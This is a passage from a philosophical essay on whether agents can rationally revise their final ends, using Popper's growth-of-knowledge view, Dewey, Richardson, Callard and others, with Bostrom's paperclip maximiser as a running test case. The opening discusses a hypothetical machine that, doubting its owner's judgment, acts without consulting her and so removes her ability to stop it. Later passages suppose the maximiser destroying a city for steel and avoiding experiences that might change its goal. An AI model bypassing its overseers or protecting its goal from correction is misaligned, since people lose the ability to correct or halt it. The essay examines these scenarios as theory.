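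They also complain that uncertainty plays an ad hoc role in Russell's account, and that he leaves it unclear what kind of uncertainty a machine needs. They expect their own approach to explain both the role and the kind. This is plausible, since a machine trying to respond to good reasons has to allow that it may be wrong about what those reasons are.

But their approach weakens the machine's incentive to defer to its owner. In the calculation above, she is a reliable judge of the plan because a good plan is one that gives her what she wants. If a good plan is instead one there is most reason to carry out, she may be a poor judge of it. Suppose the machine thinks her decision would be no better than a coin toss. Asking her then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, compared with 1 for going ahead, so the machine will go ahead. That may be for the best if the machine is good at judging ends,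 but if it is bad at judging them and confident that it is good, its owner will have lost the chance to stop it.

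## Rationality as the growth of knowledge

On the growth definition, openness to correction about aims as well as beliefs makes an agent rational. An agent with bad ideas can be as open to correction as one with good ideas. For example, a machine that is wrong about what is worth pursuing may still be able to find out that it is wrong.

The definition comes from Karl Popper's philosophy of science. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) argues that science is rational because of the way it grows. By growth he means repeatedly overthrowing theories and replacing them with better ones, rather than accumulating observations. He thinks a science that stopped growing would lose its rational character, however impressive its existing theories.

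### From problem to problem

Popper later condensed the process into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

An initial problem (P₁) prompts a tentative theory (TT). Attempts at error elimination (EE) follow, and they lead to further problems (P₂). The history of chemistry provides an example:

1. *Problem.* Chemists wanted to know what happens to things when they burn. A log leaves only a little ash, so the fire seems to carry something off.
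2. *Conjecture.* Burning things give off a substance called phlogiston.
3. *Criticism.* If that were so, things should get lighter when they burn. Antoine Lavoisier showed that iron filings get heavier, and that the volume of air shrinks when a candle burns in a closed vessel. He proposed instead that burning things combine with part of the air, which he called oxygen.
4. *New problem.* If nothing leaves the burning object, where does the heat come from? Lavoisier's answer was a weightless fluid called caloric, which later physicists criticised and abandoned in turn.

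According to Popper, Lavoisier's experiments tended to refute the phlogiston theory but didn't establish the oxygen theory. A theory covers cases that nobody has examined, so no number of successes can prove it, but it can't be true if something it rules out happens.

In practice, refutation is rarely conclusive. A measurement can be wrong, and a theory can be adjusted to fit contrary evidence, as when some chemists defended phlogiston by giving it negative weight. Popper therefore needed rules as well as logic. One rule, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is to replace a contradicted theory with whichever new alternative is most open to refutation.

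The problem comes first because people use it to decide what to look for. Without a theory to test, nobody would think of weighing iron filings before and after burning them.

### Judging how beliefs change

Two hypothetical chemistry students in 1800, Anne and Paul, both accept the oxygen theory. Paul learned it by heart and shouts down anyone who doubts it. Anne knows why chemists gave up phlogiston, and could describe an experimental result that would make her give up the oxygen theory. On Popper's view, only Anne holds the theory rationally. A chemist who believed in phlogiston in 1750 and took objections seriously was also more rational than Paul, even though his theory was false.

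Kuypers concludes in *How People Can Be Rational Despite Being Fallible* that rationality is a process of finding and correcting errors rather than a state of holding true beliefs. Newton's theory of gravity is false, but it would be absurd to call Newton irrational for proposing it. Quantum theory and general relativity can't both be true as they stand, yet physicists use both. Someone who equates rationality with coherence might worry about physicists who believe both. If rationality is instead the growth of knowledge, the conflict is a problem to work on, and the physicists would be irrational only if they refused to admit the conflict.

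Kuypers presents this as a correction to the community around LessWrong, which he thinks pays too much attention to accurate beliefs and predictions. That is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who defines epistemic rationality as *improving* the accuracy of one's beliefs. The more important difference is that Yudkowsky takes an agent's values as given, whereas under the growth definition they might need correcting, like any other ideas.

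People can be more open to criticism on some subjects than on others. Kuypers suggests that Einstein was rational about physics but perhaps not about his family. Popper may be another example, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as hostile to anything less than total acceptance of his ideas. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser could be highly rational about steel but not at all about whether to make paperclips.

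### Toulmin, Laudan and Bartley

Other philosophers agreed that rationality has to do with how ideas change, but they disagreed about what to measure.

Stephen Toulmin's *Human Understanding* (1972) argues that a person shows her rationality by how and when she changes her ideas, procedures and concepts, not by sticking to a fixed set of them. As Holzbachová explains in an article on the book, Toulmin thought it a mistake to identify reason with logic. An astronomer can use logic to work out what follows from her concepts, but not to decide when to replace them.

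One of Toulmin's examples is the change from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred astronomy. The historian Thomas Kuhn had portrayed such revolutions as shifts between frameworks that scientists cannot fully compare. In a passage quoted in Critical Rationalism's *A note on Stephen Toulmin as a critic of Kuhn and the logical positivists* (2017), Toulmin replies that this one took a century and a half, and that people argued about it at every step. Astronomy changed more radically than the methods of arguing about it. By Toulmin's standard, an astronomer who changed his mind when the arguments became good enough was more rational than one who followed Copernicus on a whim, even if the second reached the right answer sooner.

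Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) argues that scientists choose rationally when they choose the theories that make the most progress. This reverses the natural explanation that science makes progress because scientists choose rationally. Laudan scores a theory by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus the difficulties it faces, such as failed predictions and contradictions. If all problems and difficulties matter equally, a theory that solves seven problems and faces no difficulties beats one that solves ten and faces four, by 7 to 6. Scientists may still reasonably work on a theory that is behind if it is catching up quickly. Laudan leaves truth out of the score because he thinks scientists can't tell how close to it they are.

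William Bartley, a student of Popper's, holds that a rational person must be prepared to question everything. Popper had made an exception for the choice to be rational, conceding that people make it on the basis of feelings, before they start reasoning. Bartley realised that if rationalists start from an arbitrary commitment, defenders of religion can say that their own starting point is no worse.

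Bartley's solution was to apply rationalism to itself. Nobody can prove the rule "accept only what you can prove", so anyone who follows it must reject it. But people who follow the rule "hold everything open to criticism" can consistently apply it to itself, by holding that rule open to criticism too.

The philosopher John Watkins complained that Bartley was playing a game of "heads I win, tails you lose". If nobody finds a good criticism of Bartley's position, it survives, and if somebody does, the position was open to criticism, as Bartley said. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a good criticism would show that Bartley was wrong. A rational position must be open to criticism, but that is no reason to keep it after it has failed.

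Joseph Agassi, another of Popper's students, thought that rationality needs improvement more than it needs a defence. Everyone is partly rational already, and people can use the methods they have to develop better ones.

The paperclip maximiser does well by most of these standards. It gives up a theory of metal fatigue when the evidence turns against it and chooses the replacement that solves the most problems, so Toulmin and Laudan would find little to criticise. Bartley would object that it never questions its end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that critical rationalism would lose its meaning if every critical discussion qualified, including those within a sect. The maximiser resembles a sect whose members argue well about everything except its founding doctrine.

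### Objectives as ideas

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch extends Popper's account from science to all thinking, human or artificial. He argues that even copying someone requires guesswork. A child watching a man light a fire has to guess why he cuts a groove in the wood and why he gathers dry kindling. Most guesses are wrong at first, so anyone who learns this way must also be able to correct them.

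A 1994 essay from Taking Children Seriously, a group that applies these ideas to family life, credits Deutsch with seeing that Popper's cycle describes both a child learning to speak and a physicist at work. It also lists signs of openness to criticism, such as judging an idea by its content, even if it comes from a four-year-old, and assuming that you may be wrong about anything you say.

Deutsch thinks that updating probabilities is not enough for learning of this kind, because it can only adjust or choose between guesses that somebody has already made. Expected utility maximisation is similarly limited, because it includes no method for thinking of the actions and states on its lists. The paperclip maximiser therefore needs creativity too, at least to invent new ways of making paperclips.

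According to Deutsch, a thinker also has to create its objectives. It searches a space of ideas far too large to explore completely, with no objective settled in advance. "Objectives are ideas like any others", he writes, and thinkers keep modifying and improving them during the search.

He contrasts this with a chess engine, whose goal never changes. Programmers have made chess engines stronger by confining the search more and more narrowly to lines likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. A general artificial mind could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to. In the middle of a game, it might decide to play the most interesting continuation instead of a winning one, or invent a new game. It might also improve because it enjoys playing, or borrow an idea from one of its other interests. A chess engine can't have these thoughts because its designers made it good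 at chess by excluding them.

Deutsch uses William Blake's phrase "mind-forg'd manacles" for restrictions on thought, and says that to impose them on oneself is to become irrational. On his view, then, an agent that protects an objective from criticism is irrational, no matter how well it pursues that objective.

The maximiser is a slightly awkward case because its programmers gave it the goal. If it cannot consider objections to paperclips, it is like the chess engine, and Deutsch would say that it lacks general intelligence, not that it is irrational. If it can consider them but never lets them affect what it pursues, it has manacles. Bostrom's machine presumably understands ethics well enough to consider them, so it seems to have manacles.

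Calling an agent irrational in this sense doesn't have to mean blaming it. In a note added to its essay in 2025, Taking Children Seriously warns that people don't have full access to their own minds and can't always remove a block in their thinking just by deciding to.

Deutsch briefly rejects the paperclip scenario. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, human cultures suppressed new ideas so effectively that people hardly ever invented anything. This terrible misuse of creativity left people unable to solve unexpected problems, so the result was stagnation rather than a planet turned into paperclips.

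As it stands, this is a weak argument against the scenario. The cultures Deutsch describes suppressed new ideas of every kind, while the maximiser rejects them only when they concern its goal. His comparison works only if refusing to question that one goal would eventually damage the rest of the machine's thinking.

### What counts as growth

Popper's answer for science is that we should prefer theories that tell us more. Let *a* be the statement that it will rain on Friday and *b* the statement that it will be fine on Saturday. If Ct stands for how much a statement says, and P for its probability, then:

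Ct(a) ≤ Ct(a and b)

P(a) ≥ P(a and b)

The second line is the rule behind the example of Bill the accountant. It implies that if scientists only wanted to avoid being wrong, they should say as little as possible. Popper concludes that because they want their knowledge to grow, they have to propose theories that are less probable and easier to refute. Newton's theory, for example, was an advance on those of Kepler and Galileo because it unified them and made predictions that scientists could test more severely.

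Adding claims to a theory does not improve it if those claims are false, so Popper also tried to define nearness to the truth. A theory has true consequences, and a false theory has some false ones too. He proposed that one theory is nearer the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false consequences without having fewer true ones.

In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that this definition fails for false theories. Suppose it will rain but not snow on Friday, and be fine on Saturday. Anna predicts snow on Friday. Ben predicts snow on Friday and a fine Saturday. Ben seems closer to the truth, because he has added something true. But he has also added something false, that it will snow on Friday *and* be fine on Saturday. That doesn't follow from Anna's forecast, so Popper's definition doesn't count Ben's as closer.

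Removing an error causes the same problem. Clara predicts snow on Friday and hail on Sunday, but Sunday will be dry. Anna avoids the mistake about hail. However, Clara's forecast implies the true statement that either there will be no snow on Friday or there will be hail on Sunday, and Anna's forecast does not.

This was a serious problem for Popper because he particularly wanted to compare theories that are only approximately true. He accepted the result and suggested that nearness to the truth might depend on which problems are relevant. He had already said something similar about which truths are interesting. Twice two is four, but this doesn't help someone stuck on a hard problem in physics.

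But different agents have different problems. The maximiser's problems all concern paperclips, and if we count only progress on those, its knowledge may grow faster than anyone else's. Time spent considering whether to spare the city would not count as progress. Laudan's method doesn't avoid this difficulty, because somebody has to decide how important each problem is.

Progress in choosing aims is even harder to measure. Popper claims to have a criterion of progress for science. In most other fields, he says, there is change but rarely progress, and we often don't even know how to evaluate the change. Bartley suggests judging any idea by whether it solves an important problem, is consistent, has not been refuted, and is consistent with science. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is consistent, and no experiment could refute it. Whether it solves an important problem depends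 on what is important, and the maximiser and its critics disagree about that.

Some of Popper's followers would say that it is a mistake to look for a justification of the goal at all. Hans Albert argues that if we try to justify a claim, we must give reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere. Reasons for ends seem to face the same difficulty. The woman who wants to see her sister for no further reason has stopped somewhere. Albert advises giving up on justification and keeping every stopping point open to criticism.

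Miller goes further and holds that there are never good reasons for a theory or an action, only reasons against. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would let someone accept any unrefuted theory, such as a sufficiently modest version of astrology. If the same is true of ends, wanting paperclips is as good as wanting anything else until someone finds a successful objection to it.

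A defender of the growth definition therefore has to criticise how the maximiser treats objections to its end, rather than the end itself. By this standard, a man who devotes his life to collecting stamps but listens to every objection is more rational than a woman who devotes hers to curing malaria but won't listen to any. That seems right as a judgement of how they think, but less convincing as a judgement of what they have reason to do.

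### When nothing is left to learn

If an agent had solved every problem worth solving, its knowledge would stop growing, but it would be strange to call it irrational for that reason.

Popper would reply that this can't happen. He thinks our ignorance is infinite and every worthwhile theory raises new problems. If science does stop progressing, he expects the cause to be something like a lack of imagination or an authoritarian regime. He may well be right about science, but a definition of rationality should also cover the imagined agent.

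A more ordinary case raises the same difficulty. A medical researcher tests bold ideas for ten years, then discovers that a contaminated sample has ruined all her results. A careless colleague finds a cure by accident. His knowledge has grown more than hers, but he hasn't been more rational. The growth definition is more plausible if it requires openness to criticism rather than actual growth. The unlucky researcher meets this requirement, and so does the agent with nothing left to learn, provided it would still take a new objection seriously.

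Even open-minded people can't question everything at once. Popper accepts that every test takes some background knowledge for granted, but he thinks any part of it may be questioned later. So an agent can reasonably ignore the question of its final end while designing a furnace. The trouble with the maximiser is that it never returns to the question, because its present utility function assigns no value to answering it.

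### Is growth just another goal?

Defenders of the optimal-pursuit definition can say that some agents want paperclips and others want knowledge. Only agents that want knowledge are obliged to use the best methods for gaining it, which presumably include bold guesses and severe criticism. If this is right, people who accept the growth definition are merely choosing one goal that is popular with philosophers and calling every agent that lacks it irrational.

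Philosophers have had much the same argument about belief. Siegel (2019), in *Epistemic Rationality*, describes epistemic instrumentalism, a view common among naturalistically inclined philosophers that any rationality in science or belief must be a matter of satisfying goals. Kopec (2018), in *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, defends a version with several goals. Others prefer a single goal but disagree on what it is. According to *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010), the candidates include believing every truth and nothing else, having true beliefs and no false ones now, and getting as much truth and as little error as possible over a long period.

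The most influential objection comes from Thomas Kelly, who argued in a 2003 paper that what people have reason to believe doesn't depend on their goals in the way instrumentalism implies. Hannon and Woodard give a version of one of his examples in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and doesn't want to find out what happens before he watches it. A colleague comes up shouting that he always said Lucia would die. Max now has an excellent reason to believe that Lucia dies, even though believing it would only spoil his evening.

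In *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*, Bondy (2012) describes Winston, who lives in a totalitarian society. Winston knows that if he believes his society is unfree, he will probably say so and get into serious trouble. Believing that his society is free would be prudent but epistemically irrational, because the evidence is against it.

One instrumentalist reply is that true beliefs always have some value. Another, from Hilary Kornblith, is that we need reliable beliefs to get anything else we want. Hannon and Woodard answer both by pointing out that many truths seem worthless. Suppose someone decides, without any evidence, that Central Park has 1,765,920 blades of grass. We would criticise this belief even if nothing he cared about depended on the number.

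Instrumentalists can also say that following the evidence is beneficial as a general policy, even if it isn't in Max's case. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a map that you reasonably believe will lead you astray, just because it is usually reliable. Or instrumentalists can accept that people have no reason to follow the evidence when believing otherwise would benefit them enough. But then we couldn't criticise a mother who believes, against overwhelming evidence, that her son is innocent of a crime.

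Hannon and Woodard's own solution appeals to the goals of communities instead of individuals. People have to rely on what others tell them, so everyone benefits if everyone forms beliefs responsibly. We therefore hold one another to shared standards and trust people less when they violate them. These standards are "in force because they are enforced", so they apply to Max whatever he wants.

This explains well why people criticise one another's beliefs, but it is harder to apply to a maximiser that relies on nobody's testimony and that nobody can punish. Such a maximiser would still seem epistemically irrational if it believed without evidence that a furnace was safe. This suggests Kelly is right that the standards for belief don't come from anyone's goals.

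Even so, his argument gives the growth definition only limited support, because it concerns what to believe given the evidence one already has. Max has a reason to believe the news about Lucia once he has heard it, but he had no duty to look for it and could reasonably have avoided his colleague all day. Similarly, the maximiser might have to accept a good argument that paperclips are worthless if it came across one, but that doesn't mean it has to look for one. It could also accept the conclusion without changing what it pursues.

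Popper's followers can deny that the growth of knowledge is a goal an agent could simply maximise. Popper compares truth to a mountain peak almost always hidden in clouds. A climber may not know when he has reached the top, but if he comes to an overhanging wall, he knows he isn't there yet. The idea of truth can guide a search even though we can't be certain when we have found it. Deutsch adds that thinkers invent new objectives as they go. For example, nobody in 1700 could have listed understanding quantum theory as a goal.

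This doesn't fully answer the objection. A goal that is hard to specify is still a goal, and Popper himself says the task of science is to search for truth. A utility function could also assign value to every problem an agent solves, including those nobody has thought of yet. Laudan seems to have accepted a conclusion of this kind, since Hannon and Woodard list his later work among the defences of instrumentalism.

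Bartley's version of the growth definition offers a better answer, because it is about how an agent should treat all its goals, including growth. A knowledge maximiser whose only final end was to solve as many problems as possible would demolish a city to build laboratories as readily as the paperclip maximiser would strip it for steel. It would treat the argument that the knowledge wasn't worth the deaths it would cause as at most one more problem to solve, and carry on. Under the growth definition, this machine is irrational for the same reason as the paperclip maximiser, even though nothing pursues growth more effectively. So the definition can't just be an instruction to maximise growth.

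An instrumentalist could reply that openness to criticism is itself a goal, which some agents have and others don't. But almost any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal, so this reply adds little. The two sides still disagree about agents that have no interest in being open, because an instrumentalist sees nothing wrong with them. Bartley could challenge such an agent to explain why its ends should be exempt from criticism, and if it tried, it would be defending its ends by argument. But the paperclip maximiser can decline to answer and keep pursuing its goal, just as Carroll's Tortoise declines to draw the conclusion.

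## How deliberation can revise final ends

Bartley's challenge assumes that an agent can think about whether an end is worth keeping, but it isn't obvious how. To judge a means, people ask whether it serves their end. If they judge a final end the same way, by asking whether it serves something further, then that further thing seems to have been the final end all along.

The woman in the earlier example wants to see her sister for no further reason. If she decides that the visits are worth making because they make her happy, she seems to have really wanted happiness. If she can't find such a reason, she seems to have nothing to judge the visits by. Instrumentalists conclude that there is no such judgment to make, because on their view, as Fehige (2001) defines it in *Instrumentalism*, ends can't be more or less rational.

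People do change their final ends, but it is unclear whether they can do so by reasoning. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) begins with a dilemma about whether someone's new values are continuous with her old ones. If they are, she hasn't really changed. If they aren't, her old values can't have guided her to the new ones, and the change looks like something that happened to her. A solution has to describe a change that is neither an accident nor just a better way of getting what the person already wanted.

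### Choosing an end and pursuing it

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that part of the puzzle comes from confusing why someone chose an end with why she pursues it now. As a teenager, Kate doesn't know what to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career. She chooses surgery, and in time she comes to value being a surgeon for its own sake. Choosing surgery was a means to settling on a career, but she has now settled on one, so that can't be why she continues. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige.

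Schmidtz distinguishes valuing something from having it as a goal. A man values his car all day, but catching it becomes his goal only if he parks on a hill and the brake fails. Schmidtz uses this distinction to answer the objection that Kate still values having a career and that this is her real end.

So a higher end can explain why someone chose a final end without having been her real aim all along. Schmidtz accepts that Kate still needed the higher end when she chose. He traces her wish for a career to a general wish to find something to live for, and that wish to the wish to survive, since people with something to live for are more likely to survive. Once Kate has a career in surgery and other things to live for, they give her a reason to survive, because she can't pursue them if she is dead. These reasons form a circle, which Schmidtz thinks is harmless because each link is a factual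 claim about people.

An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. Kate reasons from means to ends throughout, as Schmidtz intends, and he says he is defending final ends as choices, not as ends in themselves. Street's man who counts blades of grass might have chosen just as well as Kate, if the counting absorbs him and challenges him enough.

### Finding out what an end costs

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the assumption that people know what an end is worth before they look at the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with someone who is walking to a lake:

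1. A deep ditch blocks her way, so she has to stop and think.
2. She considers jumping across or building a bridge.
3. She investigates. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side.
4. She reconsiders the end as well as the means, and decides that she doesn't want to get to the lake so much after all.
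5. She acts on her new judgement, and whether she is content with the result is evidence about what to value next time.

Dewey thinks it is irrational to fix an end before finding out what reaching it would take and what would happen afterwards. He treats a value judgement as a hypothesis to test, roughly of the form "try it, you'll like it". This resembles Popper's cycle of conjecture and refutation, except that people test the hypothesis by how they react to what they get.

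One objection is that the walker turned back only because she already wanted to avoid injury. Dewey agrees that she has to take some of her values for granted while she deliberates, or nothing would guide her. But she can question each of them on another occasion, so the regress never arrives at one highest end. This only partly solves the puzzle, because each revision still depends on other things the person values at the time.

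An instrumentalist would say that the walker's final ends never changed. She wanted a pleasant, safe afternoon, and she learned that the lake was a poor means to it. This description of her case seems right.

It fits another of Dewey's examples less well. A man who usually cares more about whether a suit is cheap and durable than whether it is stylish needs one for job interviews. He might now need style to impress employers, or he might wear the suit only once, so that durability hardly matters. So far, he is only choosing means to a job. But as he thinks about what makes one suit more stylish than another, he may also come to like style more for its own sake.

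The instrumentalist can reply that thinking about suits changed the man's tastes, as moving to Italy might have, but didn't show that his new tastes are better. Dewey answers that tastes can be more or less educated. A connoisseur and a beginner may like the same wine, but the connoisseur knows what she likes about it and has enough experience to be fairly sure she won't change her mind.

This is a reasonable account of learning about wine, but people who try heroin also like it. Dewey would tell the addict to consider the wider consequences, including what kind of person the drug is making him. That is good advice if he still cares about those consequences, but if the drug has stopped him from caring, his own reactions will no longer count against the drug.

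### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle said that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that Aristotle's phrase for what people deliberate about, things "toward the end", covers two relations. Some things cause the end, as a drug causes pain relief. Others are part of achieving it, as a long lunch by the sea might be part of a good holiday. Someone who wants a good holiday may know how to book anything she likes and still have to work out what would make a holiday good. Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that working out what the end is takes thought and is part of practical wisdom.

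According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On his view, finding out which drug relieves pain is an inquiry into facts, much like finding out which drug turns litmus paper red. Instrumentalists are therefore mistaken to call such reasoning practical, because it is really theoretical.

Henry Richardson developed the idea into a method. Richardson (1994), in the *Introduction* to his book on final ends, mentions a professional who worries so much about pollution from population growth that she has no more than one child. We can fill in how she might have reached this decision:

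1. She wants a family, but this end is vague, since it leaves open how many children to have and when.
2. She notices that another of her ends, not adding to pollution, bears on the choice.
3. She considers more specific versions of what she wants, such as a house full of children, or one child who grows up close to several cousins.
4. She adopts the version that fits best with everything else she cares about, and may adjust her other ends too.

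In the chapter *Specifying ends*, Richardson distinguishes this relation between a vague end and a specific one from both deduction and means-end reasoning. The woman can't deduce "one child" from "a family", and having one child isn't a means to having a family. The third step could still be arbitrary, since many specific ends would count as having a family. Richardson addresses this in *Rational Deliberation of Ends* with the fourth step, which is to look for the best fit among all of one's ends.

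This method handles the puzzle fairly well. No single end is the standard for all the others, because each can be a reason to adjust the rest. Fit among ends can simply be how a person treats the ends she has. It needn't be a hidden higher end, just as taking the means didn't have to be a further end in the case of Carroll's Tortoise.

A more serious problem is that fit between ends can't be the only standard. *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology* (Olsson 2014) discusses work on how organisations and engineers set goals. A designer who insists that her mousetrap must not harm the mouse or restrict its freedom has to give something up. But many conflicts are milder, such as the one between making a car cheap and making it fast, and people who study goal-setting think some conflict is unavoidable unless the goals are very modest. It may be better to live with a conflict and make trade-offs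 as they come up. The surest way to remove every conflict would be to drop all of one's ends except one. A person who did this would have ends that fit perfectly, but she would be more like the paperclip maximiser, and few people would call that an improvement.

Instrumentalists can redescribe Richardson's method in two ways. One is to say that the woman had several fixed desires and found the plan that best satisfied them all. This is plausible if she knew from the start how much each desire mattered to her, but less plausible if she had to work that out by comparing the plans.

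The other is to count the parts of an end as means to it, as with the measure and the sonata, so that having one child is a means to having a family. Schmidtz agrees that choosing the parts of an end isn't enough to assess the end. A man can consider whether to wear a maroon tie without considering whether to wear a suit. This is right about the tie, because the man already knows what a suit is and that he wants to wear one, but the woman didn't already know what would satisfy her wish for a family. Even if her choice counts as a means, she still had to work out what she was aiming at, although she never asked whether to want a family at all.

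### Aims behind aims

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell thinks that people should criticise their aims as routinely as their methods. In *Karl Popper, Science and Enlightenment*, Maxwell (2017) argues that even Popper missed a doubtful assumption in the aim of science. Suppose somebody patched a theory in physics with a separate rule for every result it got wrong. The patched theory would fit the evidence better than the original, but physicists would ignore it, because they only accept theories that apply the same laws throughout. So they aim for truths that explain things, not just any truths, and they assume that such explanations exist, which may be wrong. Maxwell adds that seeking explanations is a special case of seeking valuable truths, which people do in order to live better. This aim involves further assumptions about what is valuable.

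He calls the general method aim-oriented rationality, and thinks that people need it outside science even more. More houses, roads, cars and travel all seem desirable, but pursuing them successfully has helped to cause global warming and destroy habitats. For example, a town that wants people to drive to work faster could:

1. State the aim at several levels of generality, such as driving faster, getting around easily and living well.
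2. Identify what each level takes for granted, such as that faster driving makes it easier to get around.
3. Concentrate criticism on the most doubtful assumptions, which will often be the specific ones.
4. Change the aim and the methods together, perhaps by building homes close to workplaces instead of widening the roads.

Managers also set goals at several levels, but they do it to inspire and guide people, whereas Maxwell uses the levels to find out whether the specific goal is a mistake. Olsson compares telling a team to beat all its opponents hands down with telling it to win 12 of its 20 games by at least two goals, win three more by at least one, and never lose by more than one. The first goal is more inspiring but gives less guidance, so an organisation may want both kinds.

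Maxwell's method openly relies on higher ends. The town judges faster driving by whether it helps people get around, and judges getting around by whether it helps them live well. An instrumentalist would say that faster driving was therefore never a final end, and in this example that is correct. Maxwell can reply that even the most general aim is open to criticism. But the town can't criticise its idea of living well by appealing to a more general aim if it doesn't have one. It would have to learn from experience, as Dewey recommends, or make that idea more specific, as Richardson does. So Maxwell's method is better at showing people where to look for mistaken aims than at solving the puzzle.

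### Learning to value something new

The remaining proposal concerns people who want to value something they don't yet understand. Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) she contrasts it with self-cultivation. She says that she gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing their food seemed inhospitable, and that she tried to enjoy the meat. This was self-cultivation, since she already valued hospitality and changed her tastes to serve it.

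Her example of aspiration is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to reduce his stress or make him look sophisticated, and it takes time and money from his other projects. He could say he is doing it for the value of music, but this would sound hollow because he can't yet appreciate that value.

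Callard thinks people like Bill act on what she calls proleptic reasons. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) quotes a passage in which she says that such a reason has two faces. One reflects what appeals to the person now, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. A student learning to appreciate music may promise herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and she may also want a good grade. But unlike a classmate who only wanted the grade, she would refuse a shortcut that got her the grade without teaching her to appreciate music.

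An aspirant typically begins with a faint idea that something is worth valuing. She relies on teachers and smaller incentives to keep going. As she improves, she sees more clearly what she was after and where her earlier idea of it was wrong. She measures her progress by the value she is coming to understand, not by one she already held. If this is right, aspiration avoids the puzzle more completely than the other proposals.

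Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that someone deciding whether to have a child has no rational way to choose, because the choice would change what she most cares about, and any answer would arbitrarily favour either her old preferences or her new ones. Callard denies that the change happens all at once. As Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, people who decide to become parents first imagine parenthood, try to learn about it, and spend time with children while wondering what it would be like.

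An instrumentalist could say that Bill has a higher-order preference for new preferences, a suggestion Callard finds in the work of the philosopher L. A. Paul. She objects that such a preference would give someone the same reason to have a child as to emigrate. It doesn't explain why Bill buys a symphony subscription rather than a fishing rod.

Katsafanas gives a better redescription, based on his own experience of running. He used to hate it and constantly wanted to stop. But he liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, and he wanted to enjoy the running too. As he kept running, it became easier and he noticed more things to like about it, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they changed and multiplied. Katsafanas adds that people often act without fully understanding their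 goals, so a music student's vague idea of her goal doesn't require a special kind of reason.

He is probably right that aspiration doesn't require a new kind of reason. But his account doesn't support the claim that reasoning can't reach new final ends. He acquired a new final end by steps that all made sense to him, and no single higher end explains the whole process.

A more important limitation for judging ends is that Callard's account explains how a person can rationally approach a value she doesn't yet grasp, but not how she can tell beforehand that it is a value. Callard says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. But someone could work just as patiently at learning to appreciate cruelty, starting with a faint idea that there was something in it and looking for experienced teachers.

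### One precise end

All these examples concern people, who have many ends, most of them vague. The paperclip maximiser has only one end. Suppose that this end is also precise enough to settle what counts as a paperclip in every case.

Richardson's method then doesn't apply to the maximiser. In *Ends in deliberation*, he describes ends as multiple and in conflict with one another, but the machine has only one end, so there are no others for it to conflict or fit with. That end is also already as specific as it can be.

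Maxwell's method needs at least two levels of aims. The machine's programmers could have used it, since they presumably wanted paperclips for some purpose, and considering that purpose would have shown them that they didn't want the whole Earth turned into paperclips. The machine has only their lowest-level aim, making paperclips, and lacks the higher-level aims that would show what is wrong with that one.

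The maximiser also has no use for the kind of goal that led Kate to surgery. She chose a career because she lacked one, but the machine will never run out of things to do. Schmidtz describes a chess grand master who is more like the maximiser. The man finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. Schmidtz thinks we can question his choices even if he is completely satisfied, because he may have less to live for than he could have had. This criticism depends on the grand master having lost a capacity that the maximiser may never have had.

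The two parts of Dewey's method work differently for the paperclip maximiser. One part is weighing what must be sacrificed to achieve an end. The walker gave up the lake because she also cared about her safety, but the maximiser cares only about paperclips. If it strips a city of its steel, the only loss it counts is the paperclips the inhabitants would have helped to make. Because it has nothing else to compare paperclips with, no discovery about means can make them seem less worth having for their own sake.

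The other part, finding out what it is like to reach an end, doesn't require a second end at the start. A woman who grew up wanting only to be rich might become rich, find it dull, and then discover that she likes gardening. She had no competing end, but she could react to being rich in ways she hadn't predicted. Dewey thinks that all human ends begin like this. A newborn cries without purpose, notices that crying brings food, and only then cries in order to be fed.

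A machine with one end could therefore revise that end if it had reactions of this kind, although it might then have an incentive to avoid experiences that would change it. Great intelligence doesn't guarantee such reactions, and a machine that responds to a billion paperclips only by counting them can't be disappointed by reaching its end.

Aspiration also doesn't require a conflict between ends, but the agent must faintly appreciate something it doesn't yet value. The paperclip maximiser might take Bill's music class to learn how to sell paperclips to orchestras. It would get an excellent grade, but it would take any shortcut, like the student who wanted only the grade.

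So far we have stipulated that the machine's end is precise. In ordinary language, "as many paperclips as possible" is vague about whether a bent wire too weak to hold paper counts as a paperclip, and about whether the machine should maximise the number that exist at one time or the number that ever exist. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, asks whether it can be rational to want something vague for its own sake. Either way, a machine with this vague end would have to make it more specific before it could choose between some of its plans.

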